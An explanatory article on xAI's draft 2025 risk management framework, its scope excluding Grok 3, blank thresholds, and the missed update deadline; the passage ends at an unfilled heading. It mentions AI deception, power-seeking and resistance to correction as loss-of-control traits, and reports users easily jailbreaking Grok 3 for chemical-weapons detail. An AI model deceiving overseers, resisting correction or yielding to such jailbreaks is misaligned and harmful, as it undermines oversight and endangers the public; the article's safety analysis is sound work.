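# Grok 3 and xAI's Draft Risk Management Framework: Scope, Deadline and Revision

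## What did xAI promise in February 2025?

xAI is the American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a series of large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text of their own), and the chatbot of the same name, which people can use on Musk's social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, as Gerut reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), and the business now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence. Throughout 2025 it was still xAI.

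On 10 February 2025, xAI published an eight-page policy, "xAI Risk Management Framework (Draft)" (the "Draft framework"). It dealt with severe dangers from future models, such as someone using Grok to make a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. xAI released Grok 3 a week later, on 17 February. The company had promised to update the policy within three months, but the update took a little over six. How far xAI had committed itself depends on the draft's exact wording and on a pledge the company had made the year before.

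### Frameworks, model cards and the Seoul commitments

Such a policy, called a safety framework, is a developer's published account of how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which included xAI's draft in the count.

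A model card, or system card, is a report on one model's performance, limitations and potential dangers (Fortune, 2025). The framework sets the standard for every model it covers, and the card gives one model's results, so an outsider needs both to check a company's conduct. xAI had no model cards when Grok 3 came out. Its first appeared in August 2025, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

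The pledge dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI beside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It also carries a remark from Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who said the companies now agreed on "basic safety standards" and hoped the promises would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. The promises themselves were voluntary. (Some law has since arrived: xAI wrote its framework of December 2025 to comply with a California statute.)

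AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and assesses whether a model has breached them. Under paragraph III, each company describes the mitigations it will use to keep risks within those thresholds, such as changing how a system behaves or protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

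Paragraph IV contains the strictest commitment. Companies promise to develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can keep it there, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In Paragraph VI, they also promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to meet these commitments. A note at the end reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

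The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. That comes close to a promise to publish model cards, but it has no due date. Fortune notes that xAI had not joined the July 2023 White House pledge, in which several other companies agreed to publish such reports.

Companies were to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. xAI's draft is dated 10 February, so it was on time under the wording the companies agreed to. The British press release has "ahead of" the summit instead of "by", and on a strict reading of that phrase the draft could be considered a few hours late.

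xAI made its promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and was due to fulfil it by the Paris summit in February 2025. Some coverage has confused the two summits. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, wrongly wrote that xAI released its draft "at the AI Seoul Summit in February".

### Malicious use and its placeholder thresholds

xAI's draft divided severe risk into malicious use and loss of control. The company expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development", and "Grok" in the document means those future systems.

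Malicious use covers the use of Grok for mass violence, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or major cyber weapons. xAI wrote that Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to requests that carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of such harm, but did not explain what makes a safeguard heightened. It singled out "catastrophic malicious use events", in which weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure cause more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A massacre with rifles would fall outside that definition, although a request for help with one would still call for heightened safeguards. xAI gave no comparable figure for loss of control.

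The company named three safeguards it might use: training Grok to refuse harmful requests, "circuit breakers" that interrupt the internal patterns in a model that lead to dangerous output, and filters on what users type and what Grok writes back.

To check whether the safeguards were good enough, xAI proposed using benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, each with a threshold that Grok's score should stay under. But xAI had not chosen the thresholds. Each entry in the Draft framework's threshold column is "X%" followed by a sample figure in brackets, and the company wrote that it intended to set the real thresholds in "a future version" of the policy.

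| Test | What it asks of a model | Sample ceiling | Scores that xAI listed for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Questions with images on practical laboratory work with viruses | 15% | 22.1% for average expert virologists; 35.4% for the best language models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
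| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Multiple-choice questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, in the model's own words | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Forty professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

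xAI named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons among its concerns, but all six rows of its table cover biology or hacking. Although WMDP includes questions on chemical security, xAI proposed no threshold for them.

The sample ceilings are odder still, because wherever xAI listed a score for an existing model, the ceiling is lower. To stay under 15% on VCT, a future Grok would have to do worse than the average expert virologist and less than half as well as the best models of January 2025. On WMDP-Bio, it would have to score at least 17 points below GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The gap is about five points on WMDP-Cyber and five on Cybench, where the leading model solved fourteen of the forty challenges (35%) and Grok could solve at most twelve. The Cybench comparison is uncertain, because the 35% is a "pass@10" score, which gives a model ten attempts at each challenge, and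 xAI did not say how many attempts Grok would get.

xAI probably meant the ceilings to apply to scores measured with safeguards in place. A model may be able to answer a virology question but refuse, or a filter may block its answer, and either would lower the score. If the ceilings applied to a model's full capabilities, only a model weaker than those already on the market could pass, and it is hard to believe that a company racing its rivals planned to build one.

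xAI did not say which it meant. Some of its wording points to scores after safeguards: it called safeguards "adequate only if" Grok's performance was "within stated thresholds". Elsewhere it wrote that the benchmarks could measure Grok's "dual-use capability", which sounds like a measure of what the model knows. A single word would have settled the matter. OpenAI's framework, in a passage that METR quotes, allows deployment only for models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below.

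Scores measured with safeguards in place can also be misleading. A model that has learned to refuse can score near zero on a quiz by declining every question, even if a determined user could extract the answers with a cleverer prompt. A convincing test would have skilled people attack the safeguards and measure what they can extract. xAI promised such attacks but did not tie their results to the thresholds. METR lists seven companies whose policies provide for drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, and xAI is not one of them.

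The approach still has some merit. METR points out that xAI and Magic, a smaller AI developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at the point where a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in making such weapons, and two careful evaluators might disagree about when a model reaches that point. They would have less room to disagree about a threshold of 15% on VCT, given agreed test conditions. xAI's policy could have been one of the easier ones for an outsider to check if it had given real numbers instead of X's. But nobody can tell whether a model has breached a threshold of X%, so the policy falls short of the condition in the Seoul commitments.

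### Loss of control

xAI wrote less here, and conceded that its plans for testing and mitigation were "not yet fully developed". It named traits that could make an AI system harder to control: deception, power-seeking, a drive to spread copies of systems like itself, and resistance to correction. It then offered two kinds of test as examples.

One test is MASK, which measures honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The sample threshold is a lying rate below 50%. xAI gave no score for any existing model, so readers could not judge how demanding that threshold was. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the company later adopted the same figure as an actual threshold.

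The other kind of test measures a model's "utility functions", meaning the preferences that its choices reveal. xAI's sample figures for these tests are correlations. A model's preferences should correlate negatively with coercive power (below 0) and only moderately with non-coercive power or with spreading similar systems (below 0.5 for each). Corrigibility, a model's readiness to let people change its values, should be at least 0.2. As with malicious use, the draft uses letters as placeholders for the final numbers.

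### Risk owners, emergencies and release

xAI intended to appoint "risk owners", people with responsibility for a particular danger, and suggested one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It gave no names or job titles and did not mention any power to block a release.

The draft is more concrete about emergencies involving systems already in use. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it would notify law enforcement and take steps that could include cutting off the accounts involved. It would temporarily shut a system down if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe. Afterwards, it would investigate what had gone wrong.

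xAI intended to offer Grok in tiers. For example, only trusted partners and government agencies might get the full version. The draft then qualifies its sentence about adequate safeguards, which, read alone, seems to bar the release of any model that exceeds a threshold. xAI thought it "conceivable" that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark, and gave the example of a model that had a high risk of cyber misuse but helped defenders more than attackers.

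That argument has some merit. A test score is only a rough proxy for real danger, and a tool that finds security holes is useful to the people who patch them. But the argument is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, under which a company does not deploy at all if it cannot bring the risk below its threshold. xAI could reply that paragraph IV is about risk and that a benchmark measures only part of it. It would then need another way to decide when the overall risk was too high, and the draft does not contain one. METR's comparison of twelve companies supports this, since xAI is not among the eight that had set conditions for halting deployment or the seven that had set them for halting development.

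### "Will", "intend" and "may"

"We will" occurs seven times in the draft. In three of those places, xAI commits only to "explore" something: rewards for people who help improve its safeguards, "truth-seeking" tools, and an ID system for AI agents. The other four are plain statements. xAI will have internal and external teams attack Grok's safeguards. It will make material changes to its benchmarks or thresholds public "within a reasonable period". It will let employees report breaches of the policy anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The fourth statement is more of an exemption than a promise, since it lets some vetted users, such as safety auditors, get answers that Grok would refuse to others.

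xAI used the word "intend" for most of the measures that would constrain a release. It intended to run the malicious-use benchmarks before public deployment and to build in adequate safeguards before general release. It also intended to have security good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing Grok, a standard that doesn't cover theft by governments.

The draft uses the still weaker "may" and "could" for the choice of safeguards, the tests for loss of control, and publication. xAI wrote that it "may publish" its benchmark results and reviews of its own compliance, and that it might redact them. It could therefore follow the draft, test a model, and tell the public nothing about the results. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments calls for more public transparency than this. Companies are to disclose how they are carrying out their promises, except where disclosure would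 increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

The framework's language is cautious, as is normal in a first draft, and xAI marked every page "DRAFT". The opening paragraph ends with "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." "Plan" is weaker than "will", but this is the only statement in the eight pages with a deadline that anyone could check. xAI repeated the sentence unchanged when it reissued the draft on 20 February. Counting from 10 February, the deadline was 10 May 2025, which xAI missed.

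xAI promised an "updated version" of the framework within three months and thresholds in "a future version", but did not say these would be the same document. An update in May that still had every placeholder X would therefore have kept the promise as worded. Çelebi described the document due in May as a "finalized" framework, which is more than xAI had promised.

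## Did the draft apply to Grok 3?

As worded, the Draft framework did not apply to Grok 3. xAI limited the draft to models "not currently in development", and it was still working on Grok 3 on 10 February 2025. xAI presented the model in a livestream on 17 February, published a launch post on 19 February, and reissued the draft with the same limit on 20 February. Some phrases in the draft and the launch post suggest a wider reading, but none is strong enough to bring Grok 3 under the draft.

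### How far along Grok 3 was

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to hold a conversation, work through problems and refuse some requests. Grok 3 had finished pretraining about a month before the draft came out. Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk's January post on X: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, Junge's notes from watching the livestream, also puts the end of pretraining in early January and adds that xAI was still improving the model daily.

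Three days after the draft appeared, Musk told a summit in Dubai that Grok 3 was at times "scary smart" and that the public would see it within weeks, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). O'Sullivan's *Grok 3 Is in Its Final Stages* (2025) described the model the same day as being in its final stages. Grok 3 came out four days later. At the launch livestream, Musk called it "kind of a beta" and promised improvements "almost every day", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

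The plainest evidence that xAI was developing Grok 3 on 10 February is in its launch post of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), where the company wrote that Grok 3 and a smaller version, Grok 3 mini, were "still in training". By then, an early version of Grok 3, codenamed "chocolate", had topped Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

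The draft could have covered Grok 3 only if development ends with pretraining, so that Grok 3 was a finished but unreleased model on 10 February. But "development" normally means far more than pretraining. This narrow definition would exclude the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to which xAI credited Grok 3's reasoning, as well as refusal training, one of the draft's own safeguards.

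### Phrases that point the other way

The launch post mentions the framework in a single sentence, under the heading "What's Next for Grok 3?". xAI wrote that, following the framework's release "last week", it was "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight and adversarial robustness during training". Scalable oversight means ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand attempts to trick it.

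xAI only expressed an interest in two research topics. It did not write that it had tested Grok 3 under the framework or that it would, and the draft does not mention scalable oversight. A reader could easily conclude that xAI was applying the framework to Grok 3, because the rest of the paragraph is about Grok 3 and its continuing training.

The draft also refers to "future AI systems not currently in development, such as future versions of Grok". This wording excludes versions that were already in development, even if xAI had not yet released them, as was the case with Grok 3 on 10 February.

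The draft's use of the present tense is harder to explain. xAI wrote that "we train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. But the draft defines "Grok" as systems that xAI had not begun to develop, so it could not have been training them. The sentence may be a slip, or xAI may have had its existing models in mind. Even then, it would only describe how xAI already trained those models. It would not extend the benchmarks to them, because xAI reserved the benchmarks for "future developed models".

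xAI planned "frequent updates" to Grok 3 in the months after launch. It presented them as part of the same unfinished training, which makes an updated Grok 3 the product of work already under way when the draft appeared. The draft has no rule for deciding when an update amounts to a new model, so there is a stronger argument here than in the other cases that a heavily retrained Grok 3 was a new model, one that xAI had not begun to develop on 10 February. xAI also promised access "in the coming weeks" through an API, an interface that lets outside developers build a model into their own software. The API would give a new group of customers access to the same model.

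### Which model would have come first

If the draft did not apply to Grok 3, the first model it covered was presumably Grok 3's successor. xAI wrote in the launch post that it was "preparing to train even larger models" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training. The draft covered the first of these models if development begins when training does. But if development begins earlier, when engineers choose the data and settle the design, xAI may already have been developing that model, in which case the draft would not have covered it either.

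xAI didn't define "development", list the models it was working on or give a date when the policy would start to apply. Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered. They would have needed to know when xAI began work on each one, and companies rarely publish that. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that they could. Before a major training run, a company might tell the public or trusted partners when it expects training to start and finish, how much computing power it expects to use, and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. With start dates in hand, anyone could have applied xAI's scope clause. A simpler fix would have been to cover every model released after a given day.

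At least one early reader thought the draft described what xAI was already doing. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum, in its *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025), called the company "commendably specific" about the benchmarks it "is using to evaluate their models", and thought this would make outside audits easier. xAI had written only that it had "examined utilizing" the benchmarks and intended to run them on future models. The mistake is understandable, because the draft named tests and included a table of figures, which made it look like a working policy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written after xAI replaced the draft, more accurately calls the February text a "(not implemented) draft".

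Once the update was overdue, critics noticed that the draft applied only to unspecified future models, as Çelebi's report for Dataconomy pointed out in May. The version that replaced it in August 2025 referred to "AI models such as Grok" and left out the words about development.

### Whether the Seoul commitments allow the exemption

The Seoul commitments contain no exemption for a model that is about to launch. Under paragraph I, as reproduced by AGORA, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the model's life, including "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". "As appropriate" qualifies only the assessments before and during training, not the one before deployment.

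xAI could not easily have argued that Grok 3 fell outside the pledge for lack of ability. The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Musk introduced Grok 3 as "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", as Axios reported in *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), and xAI advertised its lead over rival models in the launch post.

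On 10 February, Grok 3 was still a week from release, so xAI could have applied the draft before deployment. The scope clause does have a reasonable defence, since any new policy has to start somewhere and a company cannot go back and assess a model before training it. The signatories also allowed for their approaches to "evolve in the future". But they promised to explain changes in their approach, "including their reasons", and xAI gave no reason in the draft for leaving out models in development.

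None of this proves that xAI broke paragraph I. The pledge required an assessment of Grok 3, and xAI could have done one under another procedure without mentioning it in the draft. But it published no such assessment, despite the promise of public transparency in paragraph VII. The commitments were voluntary, so nobody could compel xAI to show what it had done.

### The version of 20 February

xAI reissued the draft one day after the launch post. Grok 3 was already in users' hands, so this would have been a natural moment to bring it under the policy. Instead, xAI kept the scope clause word for word, along with the three-month deadline. It even kept the description of the document as the "first draft iteration". Repeating "currently" ten days later had a small side effect: any model that xAI began to develop between 10 and 20 February was within the scope of the earlier version but not the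 later one.

Apart from correcting a section number, the company changed only the exemption for vetted users. On 20 February it added another exception, for requests that "cover information that is already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". As worded, this exception applies to everyone, vetted or not.

An exception for readily available information makes some sense, because refusing to repeat what is in any encyclopedia protects nobody and a model that refuses too much is irritating to use. But this exception applies to requests that xAI had just described as carrying a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of mass violence. Much of the knowledge behind a dangerous project is public in pieces, and a capable model can help by finding the pieces, putting them in order and correcting the user's mistakes. Each answer might be "readily available" on its own even if the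 information assembled over the whole conversation is not. xAI did not say who would decide what counts as easily available, whether the test applied to single facts or to the finished set of instructions, or why it had added the exception.

### What xAI published about Grok 3

If the draft had applied to Grok 3, xAI would have intended to run the model through the draft's benchmarks before release. It would also have been bound by the draft's unqualified promise of red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards to test them). But the draft had only placeholders for thresholds, so no score could have blocked the release.

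In the launch post, xAI reported only Grok 3's capabilities. The reasoning version scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, at the highest computing setting. It scored 84.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 79.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. xAI also compared the ordinary version with models from Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and understanding of images and video. The post has no results for any of the six malicious-use benchmarks in the draft or for the honesty test MASK, and it doesn't describe any red-teaming.

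Lack of time can explain only part of the omission. The mathematics exam came out on 12 February, and xAI published Grok 3's score seven days later. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP should not have taken much longer. Red-teaming takes longer, and a company that began on 10 February might well not have finished by the launch.

Grok 3 would probably have had trouble staying under the draft's sample ceilings unless good safeguards made it refuse many of the questions. On WMDP-Bio, for example, it would have had to score well below GPT-4. The ordinary version of Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA in xAI's own table, against 53.6% for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. GPQA is a different test, so this is only a rough guide, but a model with that much scientific knowledge was unlikely to score that low on WMDP-Bio through ignorance.

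Within days of the livestream, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised the question of testing. In *Go Grok Yourself* (2025), he noted that xAI had released the model "while it was still being trained" and without a model card. He knew that xAI had a safety framework but could find no explicit statement that the company had followed it for Grok 3. He guessed that xAI did not regard the limited rollout as a real release, much as OpenAI had treated models available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. He did not attribute the missing statement to the scope clause.

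That explanation became harder to defend on 19 February, when xAI announced that paying X users could use Grok 3 and that it was extending access, with usage limits, to everyone on Grok. After reading the launch post, Mowshowitz wrote in *Grok Grok* (2025), "On safety we are totally in the dark." xAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, size, training data or training methods either, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

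In July 2025, Fortune reported that xAI had released Grok 4 "and previous versions of the model" without public safety reports.

### Reports of weak safeguards

Many users who tested Grok 3's safeguards got past them easily. Mowshowitz's first article quotes a well-known specialist in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, who wrote that an old jailbreak worked on Grok 3 on the first attempt. By 24 February, people on X were reporting that the model would answer questions about chemical weapons in detail. One of them, Linus Ekenstam, said that he and about nine others had been trying to contact xAI to have it remove some of the material or switch the model off temporarily, according to the Daily Dot (2025).

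xAI responded, at least in part. Mowshowitz, who called Grok 3 "trivial to fully jailbreak" in *Grok Grok*, gave the company credit for trying to patch some of the gaps. He also pointed out that Grok 3 ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could repair it quickly or withdraw it altogether, which is impossible once a developer has let people download a model. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that xAI later added safeguards. It also carries a warning that Grok could still give out such information, although the summaries in the entry are AI-generated and rest on press reports.

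These accounts come from posts and screenshots, which do not establish whether Grok 3's instructions would have worked. The chemistry may have been wrong, and some of the information may have been freely available anyway. The accounts are better evidence about refusals, because users do not need to test an answer to see that the model should have refused to give it.

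## What happened when the three months ran out?

xAI did not publish an updated framework in May 2025, or in June or July. The August framework, which replaced the draft, carries the date 20 August. By then xAI had released another flagship model, Grok 4, and several outside groups had criticised the company's safety work. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay in public.

### How late was the update?

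The deadline depends on when the count starts. In the first version of the draft, xAI planned an update "within three months", which makes it due on 10 May. The second version repeats the sentence, and if that counts as a new promise, the deadline is 20 May. Neither version has a date in its text, so both deadlines are calculated from the dates in the file names. The Seoul commitments set a third deadline, since the sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit.

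| Starting point | Due date | Days late on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the draft, 10 February | 10 May 2025 | 102 |
| Second version of the draft, 20 February | 20 May 2025 | 92 |
| Seoul commitments | 10 February 2025 | 191 |

10 May is the better date to use for xAI's self-imposed deadline, because the reissued draft changed almost nothing. If reissuing a draft reset the deadline, a company could postpone the final version indefinitely by reissuing the draft every few weeks. Even counting from the reissue, xAI took six months to do what it had planned to do in three.

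xAI could try a cleverer defence, which is that the version of 20 February was itself the promised update. It was a changed version of the policy, and it came out well within three months. The trouble is that the promise is still there in the second version, so xAI evidently thought the update was yet to come.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher wrote that the August framework came "six months past its self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments". Gallagher was counting from February, when the Seoul commitments fell due, rather than from 10 May. The framework came out on 20 August, 191 days after the February due date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also gives that due date as 10 February.

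Gallagher's count assumes that the February draft did not satisfy the Seoul commitments. If it did, xAI met that deadline and missed only its own later one. The assumption seems fair, because the companies had promised to set thresholds and xAI had set none. The figures "six months late" and "three months late" don't conflict, because the first is counted from the Seoul deadline and the second from xAI's own.

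### The first verdict on the draft

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, had criticized xAI from the start. On 10 February, the day the Seoul commitments fell due, its executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that graded the signatories on their policies.

The Midas Project (2025) reported in a press release on 19 February that ten of the sixteen companies, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had failed to "publicly fulfill every component" of what they had promised. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. The group also credited many of the published policies with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that deceive their makers.

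The press release did not include xAI's grade or list the components that xAI had missed. In it, the group criticised every company's thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, as vague and incomplete. The group probably had the missing numbers in xAI's draft in mind, among other shortcomings, and xAI did not add them when it reissued the draft the next day. Nothing suggests that the reissue was a response to the tracker.

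Posting as tylerjohnston on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He asked them to treat the tracker as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. This sensible caution applies more to the letter grades than to the finding that xAI fell short, because anyone can see from the draft that the thresholds are missing, while the difference between a C and a D depends on what the grader cares about.

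In the same post, Johnston wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He described two ways voluntary frameworks were supposed to help. Companies might compete to have the best framework, to win over talented staff and the public, or they might try different practices so that governments could later write the best ones into law. He saw little urgency behind the competition, and he thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. His complaint about vagueness only partly applies to xAI's draft, which names specific tests.

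### May: the date passes

The Midas Project also drew attention to the missed deadline. Çelebi reported its finding on 14 May, four days after the update was due on the earlier count and six days before it was due on the later one. A defender of xAI could still have argued then that the update wasn't due until 20 May, but that argument no longer held once the date had passed.

Çelebi also faulted the draft for its limited scope and for failing to explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. xAI did name some possible safeguards, but it gave no method for choosing among them or for deciding when the chosen ones had failed and others were needed. xAI could have fixed this in an update without running any new tests, so it is a fairer criticism of a late document than a demand for finished science would be.

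In the same article, Çelebi mentioned two reports that have less to do with the deadline: that Grok would digitally undress women in photographs on request, and that it swore more freely than ChatGPT or Gemini. Undressing women in photographs is a serious harm, but it is not one of the severe risks in the draft, so an on-time update of the same kind would not have addressed it. A study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, is more relevant. According to the article, it found xAI's practices "very weak".

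### July: Grok 4 arrives first

xAI released Grok 4 in July, with the revised framework now about two months overdue. The draft was still the only framework the company had, and it is uncertain whether even that applied. xAI's launch presentation put the pretraining of Grok 4 on a par with that of Grok 3, and the company charged outside developers the same prices for both. The two may therefore share a pretrained model, in which case xAI could have argued that Grok 4 was already in development in February and so fell outside the draft. If xAI trained it afresh, the draft probably covered it, and xAI should have run the six malicious-use benchmarks before release, as it had said it intended to do.

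Critics complained that xAI was offering one of the most capable models in the world without a real safety plan, and that the update it had promised within three months had not appeared after five. Some also said that xAI had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, denied this. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hendrycks wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no details of the results.

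Hendrycks was in a position to know, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve him, but outsiders learned little from his post. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. He called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but model cards normally include the answers to questions like his. A finished framework would have helped with the last question by setting in advance which results were too high.

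Nolan asked xAI whether a system card for Grok existed and whether the company would release one, and got no reply. The questions were about the card, not the overdue framework, so xAI's silence is only indirect evidence of how it would have responded to a question about the deadline. The company could explain itself in public when it chose to. That same month it apologised after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. When Grok 4 was found to be searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI described the cause, changed the model's instructions and posted the details online.

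xAI did answer at least one outside inquiry about safety after missing the deadline. On 28 May, less than three weeks after the missed date, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sent a survey to seven AI companies for its report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The nine questions covered safety practices, frameworks and teams. xAI, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI replied, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not.

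The Institute published its index on 17 July, the same day as Nolan's article. Six outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 24 June, so they did not consider Grok 4. xAI came fourth of the seven with a D overall. Its best grade was a C-plus for information sharing, where companies got credit for answering the survey. Its worst grades were two Fs. One was for risk assessment, where the reviewers looked at tests that companies had actually carried out and gave xAI a score of zero.

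xAI got a D-plus for its safety framework. Google DeepMind and Meta got the same grade, which is surprising because neither had left its thresholds blank. SaferAI supplied the analysis for this category, which covered how companies identify risks, set measurable thresholds, reduce the risks and assign responsibility for them. The credit xAI got for including numerical tests may have offset what it lost by leaving them unfinished, or the reviewers may have thought poorly of all three frameworks. Each grade is an average across a few reviewers who could weigh the evidence as they liked, so the tie doesn't mean much.

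Along with the grades, the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to "boost current draft safety framework to match the efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI", and to publish its test results in future model cards. It said these steps would take "relatively modest effort". If that is right, the work can hardly explain a three-month delay, though a shortage of people might. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on Zach Stein-Perlman's blog AI Lab Watch, puts xAI's safety staff at "only a few". A small team that was also preparing Grok 4 for release could well have finished a policy document late. That would be a believable excuse, but it would also mean that xAI had prioritized the model over the policy.

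When Stein-Perlman reposted the article on his own site a week after it first appeared, he noted that xAI had not replied to him either.

### Does a missed framework deadline matter?

In July, people who follow AI safety disagreed about the overdue framework. Some who worry a great deal about advanced AI thought the delay was a minor matter.

Some critics of risk management frameworks argue that companies write them, interpret them and judge their own compliance, and that hardly any company has committed to stop when the risk gets too high. Some frameworks may even do harm by giving the public the impression that the danger is under control. On this view, a responsible AI company should first speak openly about catastrophic risk and press governments for serious regulation, and publishing a framework is a much lower priority. Musk had long spoken openly about catastrophic risk, but it was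 less clear what xAI was lobbying for in 2025.

Later events gave this argument some support. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In February 2026 Anthropic, whose policy Gallagher considers the strongest any frontier company had made, dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. If a company could drop the core commitment of the best framework, three months without an update to one of the weaker ones looks like a small loss.

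Even a framework that cannot restrain anyone is informative, because it shows whether a company has thought about the problem. If a model scores high on a test of biological knowledge, one company might plan to add safeguards until the score drops, while another might plan to add safeguards and then test how hard they are to break. The second company understands the problem better. A framework also shows whether a company has any plan for a model that works against its makers. If a company gives no reason to believe its best model is safe, outsiders have grounds to doubt that it has one.

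xAI's draft does poorly by these standards, though its promise of red-teaming and its unfinished section on loss of control count for something. The update was xAI's chance to show that it had got further. Its absence in July therefore told outsiders something, even if they expected little from the document.

This stems from a disagreement about what an AI company can achieve. Some people believe that nothing a company is likely to do would make it safe to build systems far more intelligent than humans. They see little importance in how companies' preparations differ, and think a company matters mainly because it can help or hinder rules that might prevent such systems. Others think careful preparation could make the difference between a disaster and a narrow escape, and doubt that any single company has much influence over regulation. They have good reason to care whether xAI had a plan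 by the time it released Grok 4.

The choice between frameworks and regulation has since become less stark, because laws in California and New York now require frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher describes. This is close to the second of Johnston's two hopes, except that the laws largely let companies decide what the frameworks contain. Treating a framework as optional matters more when the law requires companies to follow it, although California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

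In July, even those who thought the frameworks nearly worthless agreed with the other camp that a company should do what it has said it will do, and that xAI had badly failed to. xAI's best remaining defence is that it had written only "we plan". In February, Johnston had written of Meta's framework that stating an intention in public is good "but it does not a commitment make". Plans do change, but xAI could easily have posted a short notice in May with a new date, and it does not appear to have done so.

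## What did the August 2025 framework change, and did it cover Grok 3?

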